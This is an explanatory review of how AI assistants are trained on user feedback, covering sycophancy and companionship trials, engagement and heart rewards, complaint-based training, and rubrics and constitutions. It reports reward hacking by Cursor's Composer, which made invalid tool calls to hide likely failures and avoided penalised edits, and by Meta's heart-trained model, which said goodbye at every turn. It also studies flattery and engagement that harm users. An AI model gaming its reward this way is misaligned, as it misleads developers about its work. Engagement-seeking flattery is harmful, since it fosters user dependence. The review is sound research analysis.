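The 2024 experiment used simulated users, and it shows what training on feedback can produce, not what any company's training has produced. The 2025 Claude data are only weak evidence for the concern. Signs of disempowerment potential were more common in conversations with users who seemed vulnerable, but people in a crisis also ask different questions from people who are calm. That could explain the difference without the assistant having learned to treat them differently.

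### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

To learn whether approval lasts, researchers have to follow the same people over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults in the UK talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All the chatbots used the same Llama model, but the researchers added or subtracted a direction in its internal activations to make some versions behave more like a friend, with jokes, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, and others more formal.

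The table shows how much higher people scored, on scales from 0 to 100, with the friendlier versions than with the formal ones.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
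| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The friendlier versions lost most of their lead, partly because people tired of them and partly because people warmed to the formal ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers use in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. People still found the friendlier versions slightly more engaging on the twentieth day, so on these figures first impressions correctly identified the more engaging versions but exaggerated the difference. A reward model fitted to first impressions would probably make the assistant too friendly.

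People stayed attached to the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, more steeply with the friendlier versions, though mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a formal one, one more would develop this pattern.

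The friendlier versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but after four weeks they had made no measurable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. But the emotional group was no worse off than people in a separate trial who used the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations may simply not have helped.

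People liked moderately friendly versions best and reacted badly to the most extreme one, so users' ratings do limit how friendly a model trained on them would become. But attachment and the wish for more companionship also peaked at the moderate level. A developer who trained for approval could therefore end up near the setting that makes people most attached.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested the effects of agreement rather than friendliness. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a chatbot that supported their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Unlike the experiments on advice about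 quarrels, this study included a neutral chatbot for comparison.

Over three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot consistently found it more helpful than people with the other chatbots found theirs, and they felt better after talking to it. They also felt increasingly understood by it, although it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. In contrast, the appeal of the friendlier chatbots in the other study faded, so people may tire of a chatbot's simulated emotions sooner than they tire of its agreement. But the two studies used different models and measures.

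By the end, people who had used the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who had used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent no less time with other people, and their general mood did not differ. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to a higher standard of comparison, because people had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by those around them. The effect is small and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated.

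If three weeks of a chatbot's agreement make dinner with a friend disappointing, a user who rates each conversation is unlikely to take that into account, because the dinner doesn't feel like something the chatbot did. The user would probably miss the effect even when rating in hindsight, since they would have to know how the dinner would have felt without those three weeks.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss the same situation with all three kinds of chatbot, for three turns each, and choose which one they most wanted to continue with. The chatbots were unlabelled and appeared in random order. The agreeable one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Users were comparing something close to whole conversations, and they still favoured agreement. The study also avoids one weakness of the thumbs data, because everyone had tried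 the alternatives.

### People who use chatbots most

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. By the end, people were slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

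On average, people used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for nearly 28. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But these results don't show that longer use caused the harm, because people chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may turn to ChatGPT more.

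The experiment is also a reason not to measure harm by time spent. People who used the more expressive voice talked longest, about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for text. Yet at the same amount of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Fang and colleagues found that such advantages shrank among heavier users.

The evidence for longer periods is only observational. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first tended to still do so at the second survey, when heavier use was associated with lower wellbeing. This association was mostly explained statistically by heavier users spending less time with other people, which was itself linked to lower wellbeing.

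Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with others and later wellbeing in the same survey, so people may have talked to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends, even though the analysis adjusted for people's initial wellbeing. The link from early use through later use to wellbeing was also weak, at 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of early use. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer again, and they may have fared differently.

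None of these studies found that steady use made people clearly better off. Sharma and colleagues cite another randomised trial, by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), which also found no lasting benefit to wellbeing. *Tailored to you* (2026) says that people in that trial reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. If people act on advice, it has influenced them, but it may not be good advice.

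### People who want comfort or direction

A defender of users' approval can reply that these people are getting what they want. Someone who has had a terrible day may want sympathy rather than a balanced assessment. Feeling better for an hour is a real benefit, even if it doesn't change their answers to a questionnaire four weeks later. People also hand decisions to others for good reasons. A patient follows a doctor's advice because the doctor knows more, and a busy person may not care who words a difficult email.

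Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. On their definition, deferring to someone is disempowering only when it leaves the user with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. They also say the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", not only a weakness of short-term feedback.

Users have defended agreeable models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some complained that they had lost a friend. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimated could be about 100,000 people. The protesters had used both models long enough to compare them, so their view was not just a first impression.

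The 500 people who compared three chatbots also seem to have understood what they were choosing. Those who picked the agreeable one chose sensibly if they wanted company rather than advice. Most of them said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

This reply works best for benefits that users can feel. It doesn't cover someone who wanted the truth and gives a thumbs-up because they now believe in a conspiracy that doesn't exist. A preference for comfort also doesn't show that people would accept its downsides, since nobody told the 500 that three weeks of agreement might make their friends seem less understanding.

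It is also hard to find a time to ask users when their answer would settle the question. Before they spend months with an agreeable assistant, they don't know what it will be like, and afterwards the assistant may have changed what they want. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a friendlier chatbot increased people's wish for AI companionship, while a single conversation with one had no clear effect a month later.

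## Learning from what users do

Most people never click a rating button, but everyone who reads a response does something next, such as copying it, asking for another, complaining, or closing the window and coming back the next day. A behavioural signal is evidence of quality that a developer takes from such actions. It requires no extra effort from the user, and it can reflect more than a choice between two responses does, because people often act after trying the response out.

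The table lists eight signals, roughly in order of how soon they appear.

| Signal | What it records | What else could cause it | How an assistant could improve it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a response | The user wanted the text elsewhere | Pasting an error into a search engine | Write finished-looking text where a question would serve better |
| Asking for another response | The first one disappointed | Curiosity, or collecting several ideas | Sound so sure that nobody looks for an alternative |
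| Rephrasing or complaining | The response missed something | An unclear request, or a change of mind | Agree with the user and hide mistakes |
| Editing a draft | How far the draft was from what the user needed | Adding personal details | Write bland drafts that leave little to change |
| Keeping or deleting suggested code | Whether the code survived | Nobody checked it, or the plan changed | Suggest only short, obvious code |
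| Finishing a task | The tests pass or the booking exists | The user did the hard part | Avoid hard tasks, or weaken the tests |
| Length of the conversation | How many messages the user sent | Confusion, or repeated failure | Give the answer in pieces |
| Returning the next day | The user opened the product again | Habit, a deadline or dependence | Flatter the user and encourage attachment |

Later signals, such as whether a user returns the next day, come closer to measuring the benefit of the whole interaction, but they make credit assignment harder because the user may have read forty responses before leaving.

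### Users who do nothing

If a user copies a response, it was probably useful, but an uncopied response may have been useful too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that people often copy a factual answer they like but rarely copy anything from a casual chat. Let s be the chance that a user likes a response, and t the chance that a user who likes a response of this kind copies it. Then

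P(liked, given not copied) = s(1 − t)/(1 − st).

Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of chat responses. They copy 60% of the factual answers they like, 5% of the chat responses they like, and nothing they dislike. Users would then like 62% of the factual answers they don't copy and 79% of the chat responses they don't copy. A reward model that treated every uncopied response as bad would be wrong about most of them.

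Wang and colleagues train one network to estimate s and another to estimate t, then count each uncopied response as partly liked. They prove that this introduces no systematic error if the estimated probabilities are right. That is a strong assumption, because a copying rate of 48% fits s = 0.8 and t = 0.6 as well as s = 0.6 and t = 0.8. They tested the method on existing datasets of rated responses, with simulated copying.

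Developers could also record smaller actions. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers and used webcams to follow their eyes as they read. A reward model based on these signals predicted preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for one that used only the text.

### Complaints and corrections

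In their next message, users can explain what was wrong with a response, which they can't do by clicking on the one they prefer. They may also write that message after they have run the code or tried the recipe.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4o look for messages expressing satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat. About 12.8% of the conversations contained such messages. When a user was dissatisfied, the response they had complained about became the rejected response in a preference pair. GPT-4o then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote the chosen response. This produced 20,281 pairs.

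Training on these pairs raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. But the win rate also reached 32.5% when the model was trained on pairs that GPT-4o had written and judged without user feedback. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from copying a stronger model.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to isolate what the complaints add. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that users had complained about, either with access to the complaint or from the original request alone. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. The table gives results for WildChat on two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has short questions written for the benchmark, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

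| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Rewrites from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved performance on the short questions but hurt it on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to infer what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions, such as those in WildBench, less closely.

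Praise was also a poor guide. In LMSYS, a set of conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, many users who praised a response did so to encourage the model to break its safety rules.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation rather than the feedback. They planted errors in good responses and asked models to revise the responses, with or without a user's comment. They also had models revise responses that real users had complained about, again with or without the comment. In the real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. The smaller model did so 53% and 26% of the time.

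They then took the cases where only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. With the larger model's revisions, it picked the fixed one in 34% of the real cases and 54.6% of the cases with planted errors. A judge sees only the original request, which may not show what a particular user wanted. That could explain some of its wrong choices in the real cases, but not those in the planted cases, because the planted errors were meant to make the response wrong for every user.

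The figures for real conversations are uncertain because the AI check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human labels (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual responses but did not train an assistant on the revisions. Their result makes the poor WildBench scores less conclusive, but it does not show that training on complaints works.

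Filtering the training data seems to matter a great deal. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified 26.5% of the user messages in WildChat as new attempts that included feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the responses that had prompted those new attempts, and was then trained to prefer the rewrites. Its win rate against the original ChatGPT responses rose by 2.5 points when the researchers used all the rewrites, and by over 20 points when they kept only pairs that a reward model rated as high-quality. The method therefore still depends on a reward model's ratings.

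With a summary of each user's preferences in the prompt, the untrained model won 31.3% of these comparisons. Training on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised this to 47.3%, and training on rewrites that used the feedback raised it to 54.9%, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't require the feedback. A language model judged these comparisons, but ten people who compared responses also preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

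A newer method needs no rewrites. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and measure how much it changes the probability of each token in the earlier response. The credit for a token is

log(probability with the next message / probability without it).

In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence and objects. If the objection lowers the probability of a superfluous word from 0.4 to 0.1, that word receives a credit of log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 and becomes less likely in future. If the user's next message changes the subject instead, the credits stay close to zero.

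After training on about 50,000 such exchanges from conversations chosen for their feedback, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard technical prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model. A user who wrongly corrects a true answer could also teach the model to stop giving that answer.

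All these methods miss mistakes that users don't see, such as the wrong answer about a visa.

### Hearts in Meta AI

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press on a response to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts were more closely associated with people still using the chatbot in their second week. But only about one response in 1,000 gets a heart, and they treated every other response in the training data as a negative example.

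Researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score well on helpfulness, safety and hearts. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
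| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. A reward model trained on annotators' choices measured the fall in helpfulness, which is an average over all the test responses.

People often add a heart when they end a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes wrote goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues conclude that the training mainly changed the model's personality.

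The reward model had looked reliable beforehand. Its average scores for ten earlier models correlated at 0.95 with the hearts those models received. But Meta had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so the test couldn't show how a model would behave once training rewarded it for saying goodbye.

### Code that programmers keep

The Cursor code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and lets them accept it with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train it on these decisions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

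0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best to show a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The developers set that threshold, and with it how annoying a useless suggestion has to be before silence is better.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, programmers with the same opportunities for suggestions would have accepted about as many as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

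Acceptance was an imperfect guide to time saved in the timed programming tests, and rejection can be misleading too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system that records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still reading.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, with rewards based on how users later respond to its work. The developers can release a retrained version every five hours. In a live test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also became 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

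Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties. The developers had been discarding records in which it made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. It began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. As in single-response training, the reward did not measure what happened after a question.

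The developers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits, so they changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, who want their work done, than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. This is plausible for failures that a programmer can see, but less so for a security flaw that goes unnoticed for years.

Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour. As agents take on longer tasks, the developers expect users to respond less often, but to a finished result rather than a single edit.

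### Conversations that go on longer

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes methods meant to make these chatbots more engaging. One method labels a response as good if the user sends at least K more messages after it, so when K = 1, any reply counts.

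They fitted reward models to such labels and left the chatbot unchanged. In early tests, the chatbot wrote four responses to each message and the reward model picked which one to show. Results improved steadily with more data, and with 24 million labelled responses even a small reward model made conversations about 50% longer. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the approach lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. Reward models trained on labels from inside a conversation can therefore change what people do over the following weeks.

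Irvine and colleagues regard engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot, which is reasonable if people come to be entertained. But they measure how much people use the app, not how they feel afterwards. For an ordinary assistant, the same labels could penalize helpful responses. For example, the response that fixes a slow laptop is likely to be the last in the conversation, so it would be labelled as bad.

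Training on users' heart reactions led Meta's model to end conversations, while Chai's labels favoured responses that prolonged them. Both methods raised the metric their developers were tracking, but neither metric measures whether users got what they wanted from the conversation.

### Acting against one's own wishes

Rewarding engagement assumes that people's behavior reflects what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops this assumption in a mathematical model of people using a media platform. Each user has both impulsive and reflective preferences. If the next item is tempting enough, the user takes it, even when on reflection they would rather stop.

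In a simplified example with invented numbers, someone opens a feed to see a few items that are worth 5 to them in total. Every item after those reduces the visit's value by 1, but each time, the next one has a probability p of tempting them to stay. On average, they will see p/(1 − p) extra items. If p is 0.5, they see one extra item and the visit is worth 4. If p is 0.9, they see nine and the visit is worth −4.

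A platform that rewards long visits would move towards the second case. Once p passes five-sixths, the user would do better not to open the feed, and may eventually delete the app. Engagement can therefore rise for a long time and then collapse. Adding more worthwhile items would also lengthen visits, but would leave the user better off. Visit length doesn't show which change has occurred, so it can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare.

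Evidence from Twitter supports the basic point. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotional tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected.

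Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the number of angry and hostile tweets they saw, but it may also have shown them more of what they already agreed with. Asking people what they want is not a complete remedy, as the experiments with agreeable chatbots also suggest. Training an assistant for engagement might affect users more strongly than ranking a feed for engagement, because an assistant writes each response for one reader, while a feed can only choose among tweets other people wrote.

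### Code and companionship

A behavioural signal is most trustworthy when the action it records is close to the user's goal. A programmer who asks for a function wants working code in the project. If the code is still there after a month of tests and reviews by colleagues, it has mostly met that goal, though this is less certain for code that nobody has read.

It is much harder to tell what someone wants from a two-hour conversation with a companion chatbot. They may be enjoying the evening, getting through a bad one or avoiding their friends, and the log looks the same in each case. Some participants in the four-week trial of friendlier chatbots came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which is close to the conflict that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe. Rewarding long sessions would mean treating those people as successes. Rewarding short sessions would be no improvement,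 because people leave both when they feel better and when the chatbot is no use to them.

Most uses of a general assistant fall between these two. A user who sends the assistant's cover letter unchanged may have liked it very much or may have had no time to edit it before the deadline.

### Whose behaviour, and with whose consent

Heavy users dominate behavioural data unless the developer corrects for it. Someone who sends 50 messages a day produces 350 times as much data as someone who sends one a week. People who give up on an assistant stop producing data, although they may have had the best reasons to complain. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations with 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten.

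Users also give feedback selectively. Shi and colleagues found messages expressing dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, and they warn that their data may underrepresent satisfied users. Some complaints reflect one person's taste. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, an AI filter classified only 47.9% of users' comments as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

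Users may not realize that deleting a line of code can train a model, whereas they know they are giving an opinion when they pick one of two responses. WildChat openly offered free access to a chatbot in return for users' conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance wherever developers learn from interactions, and Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on conversations may leak private information. Tracking users' eyes through a webcam would require much more trust than logging which responses they copy.

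Asking users for consent also changes the data. A lawyer with a confidential file or a patient worried about a diagnosis has more reason to refuse than someone who wants a limerick, so the assistant would learn least from some of the conversations that matter most. Users who agree may also behave differently because they know that models will learn from them. Jin and colleagues expect this knowledge to lead users to give more written feedback. That would provide more information for training, but knowing that models learn from feedback would also give people who want to manipulate the assistant a reason to try.

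## Judging responses by written standards and users' own long-term aims

Ratings, clicks and return visits all measure what users did or liked. A developer can instead write down what a good response should do and have a judge check whether each response does it. The student who asked about working on a visa may prefer the confident wrong answer, but that answer fails the criterion "states the rule correctly".

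A rubric is a list of criteria for one kind of request. A constitution is a longer document with general principles for every conversation.

### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a developer writes this rubric for visa questions, and an AI judge applies it to the two responses the student saw. The criteria and points are invented.

| Criterion | Points available | "Yes, you can work part-time" (wrong) | "Probably not, but ask the immigration office" |
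|---|---|---|---|
| States the rule correctly | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Makes clear how certain it is | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says where to check | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives a plain yes or no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Dividing by 10 gives rubric scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The developer can use these as the reward or add them to the score from an ordinary reward model:

total = reward model's score + w × rubric score.

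If 70 students in 100 choose the confident answer, a reward model fitted to their choices scores it higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The rubric scores the correct answer higher by 0.8, so the correct answer gets the higher combined reward once w, the weight on the rubric score, exceeds about 1.06. Someone has to choose w, as with the weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT's reward.

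The rubric helps here only because the judge knows the visa rule. If the judge shares the student's mistake, it awards the first five points to the wrong answer, which then wins by 6 to 4. Giving the judge the official rules would fix this, but many questions have no such text.

Graders can also use a criterion to credit a response for its likely later effects without simulating them. "Asks when a request has two likely meanings" would favour the response that asks which Georgia the traveller means. But whoever wrote the criterion was predicting that asking would help, and that prediction is applied to every case the wording covers, including those in which 99 users in 100 mean the country.

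When the written standards are general principles, a developer can have the assistant do some of the judging itself. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses in light of written principles, then trains on the rewrites. A model also compares pairs of responses against the principles, and its choices train a reward model in the usual way. These comparisons are still between individual responses rather than whole interactions.

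### Rubrics in two speech models

The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese AI developer StepFun, documents a mixture of rubrics and comparisons. The model it describes listens to speech and answers in text. Its predecessor learned from answers that a program could check. StepFun found that long training of this kind made models more accurate but also terse and emotionally flat in conversation.

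For the new model, StepFun used a generative reward model that compares each response with a reference response to the same conversation:

g = R(history, response, reference; c), reward = φ(g).

Here c is a rubric if the request has one and is empty otherwise. The judgement g has several levels, so it can distinguish a slightly better response from a much better one, and φ turns it into a number. The judge uses rubrics for explicit requirements, such as a format or an instruction the user gave several turns earlier, and compares responses without a rubric for tone and naturalness. When StepFun trained on the two kinds of judgement in separate stages, the later stage tended to undo what the model had learned in the earlier one, so StepFun trained on both together.

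| Benchmark | Step-Audio-R1 (checkable answers) | Step-Audio-R1.5 (rubrics and comparisons added) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversations of several turns | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| Questions about how the speaker sounds | 64.4 | 82.8 |
| Spoken mathematics | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 72.5 | 78.0 |

The largest gains came on tasks that depend on the conversation or the voice, while performance on mathematics got slightly worse. StepFun did not test a version without rubrics, and the new model had also trained on example conversations before this stage, so we can't tell from the figures how much the rubrics contributed. StepFun describes its human judgements as covering whole interactions, but the formula scores only one response to a given history and doesn't include anything that follows.

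The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar recipe for a model that holds live spoken conversations. The main reward comes from comparisons, with rubric scores added for qualities such as coherence across turns and faithfulness to what the user said earlier. People who tried the model in a mobile app rated it 10 points above the next-best system, but again no reported test isolates the effect of the rubrics. Neither report describes criteria about what happens to the user afterwards.

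### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

The two best-known written standards address later effects. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish helpfulness from "pleasing the user". They want Claude to consider what a person is asking for, the goal behind the request, the standards the person takes for granted, their right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. Claude should consider how the user's life goes in the long run as well as what they want right now.

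Anthropic writes that Claude should avoid being sycophantic or encouraging excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's interest. It accepts reliance that the person would approve of on reflection. For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. But if a user has said they want to improve their programming, an assistant that always hands over finished code would be failing them.

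OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The document now rests on five values, including honesty and human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the passage closest to the problem of short horizons. It criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it and help them think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

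Anthropic calls the constitution a crucial part of training but says that Claude's outputs might not always match it. OpenAI likewise says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out, but OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. A standard has no effect on training until somebody measures whether the model meets it. Anthropic says it uses sycophancy as one of its metrics because telling people what they want to hear in the moment may harm their long-term wellbeing.

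### Standards for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that written standards are closer than they may seem to what training on human preferences already does.

One argument for written standards is that annotators already apply a standard. A person hired to say which of two responses better follows the instructions is judging how good each response is of its kind, not reporting what they want for their own life. In the same way, a teacher who dislikes sonnets can still say which pupil wrote the better one. Annotators' choices are therefore evidence about a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and the reward model learns an approximation of it. If that standard is the real target, developers should state it and debate it openly.

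Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving a mathematics problem, where people can usually weigh cost against quality. But judging one travel plan better than another does not show how to weigh travel against savings or family. Reward models trained on such judgements do not represent what a person wants across different parts of life over a long period.

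Adding up the scores over many tasks would create a new problem. If c is the task the user has set and s the state of the interaction, the total is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

An assistant that maximises U has an incentive to steer the user towards tasks that score well. Suppose cover letters score 0.9 on average and conversations about whether to change career score 0.5. The assistant gains 0.4 each time it turns a career conversation into a cover letter, perhaps by assuring the user that her doubts will pass. Training on one response at a time avoids this incentive because the episode ends before the user sets another task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have preferences within each task but none between tasks, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

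For a general assistant, they propose aiming for the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without taking a position on which is best. It recognises that someone's values can matter more than their latest request, and it lets those values change without manipulation. It also considers other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person in anger.

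The argument about annotators is weaker for users who choose between two responses in their own conversations. A student who picks the confident answer about her visa may well be choosing what she wants, without applying any standard. The ideal also doesn't settle hard cases. After a quarrel, a good assistant could offer sympathy or point out the user's share of the blame, and people who agree on every feature of the ideal could still disagree about which to do first.

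A written standard is easier to change than preference data, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes as a static snapshot taken when the annotators made their choices. A developer can revise a sentence of the standard in a day and have an AI judge mark the old responses again, but models already in use will not change until the developer retrains them.

### Who writes the standard

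Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own standards. They see more conversations than anyone else and can test whether a principle works in training, but they also sell the product, and most users have never read the standards. Mowshowitz adds that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples give little help in difficult cases.

The public or outside experts could write the standard instead. Immigration lawyers would write a better rubric for visa questions than most annotators would. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues want Anthropic to tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide what a good assistant is.

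OpenAI compared what members of the public thought of responses with how an AI judge ranked them when told to apply the Model Spec. The two mostly agreed when the judge was a GPT-5 model. This is mildly reassuring about the Spec, but the judge had already been trained on human preference data, which could explain some of the agreement.

The standard can also come from the user. In January, an applicant might tell her assistant that she wants to learn to write her own letters and doesn't want finished drafts. A judge could then mark later responses by whether they help her learn, an aim that other users' choices could not reveal. In March, two hours before a deadline, she asks for a finished letter. A judge that used only her January instruction would mark down the draft she now needs. Under the current Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, models should use what they know of a user's history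 without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the present request. On that reading, the assistant should write the letter, perhaps adding a sentence on how it is built.

### What users would want on reflection

Users rarely state their aims, so a developer might try to work out what each user would want if better informed. A job applicant who asks for a cover letter without knowing that the job requires a licence would presumably rather hear about the licence first. This case is easy because the assistant can tell her about the licence and see whether she still wants the letter.

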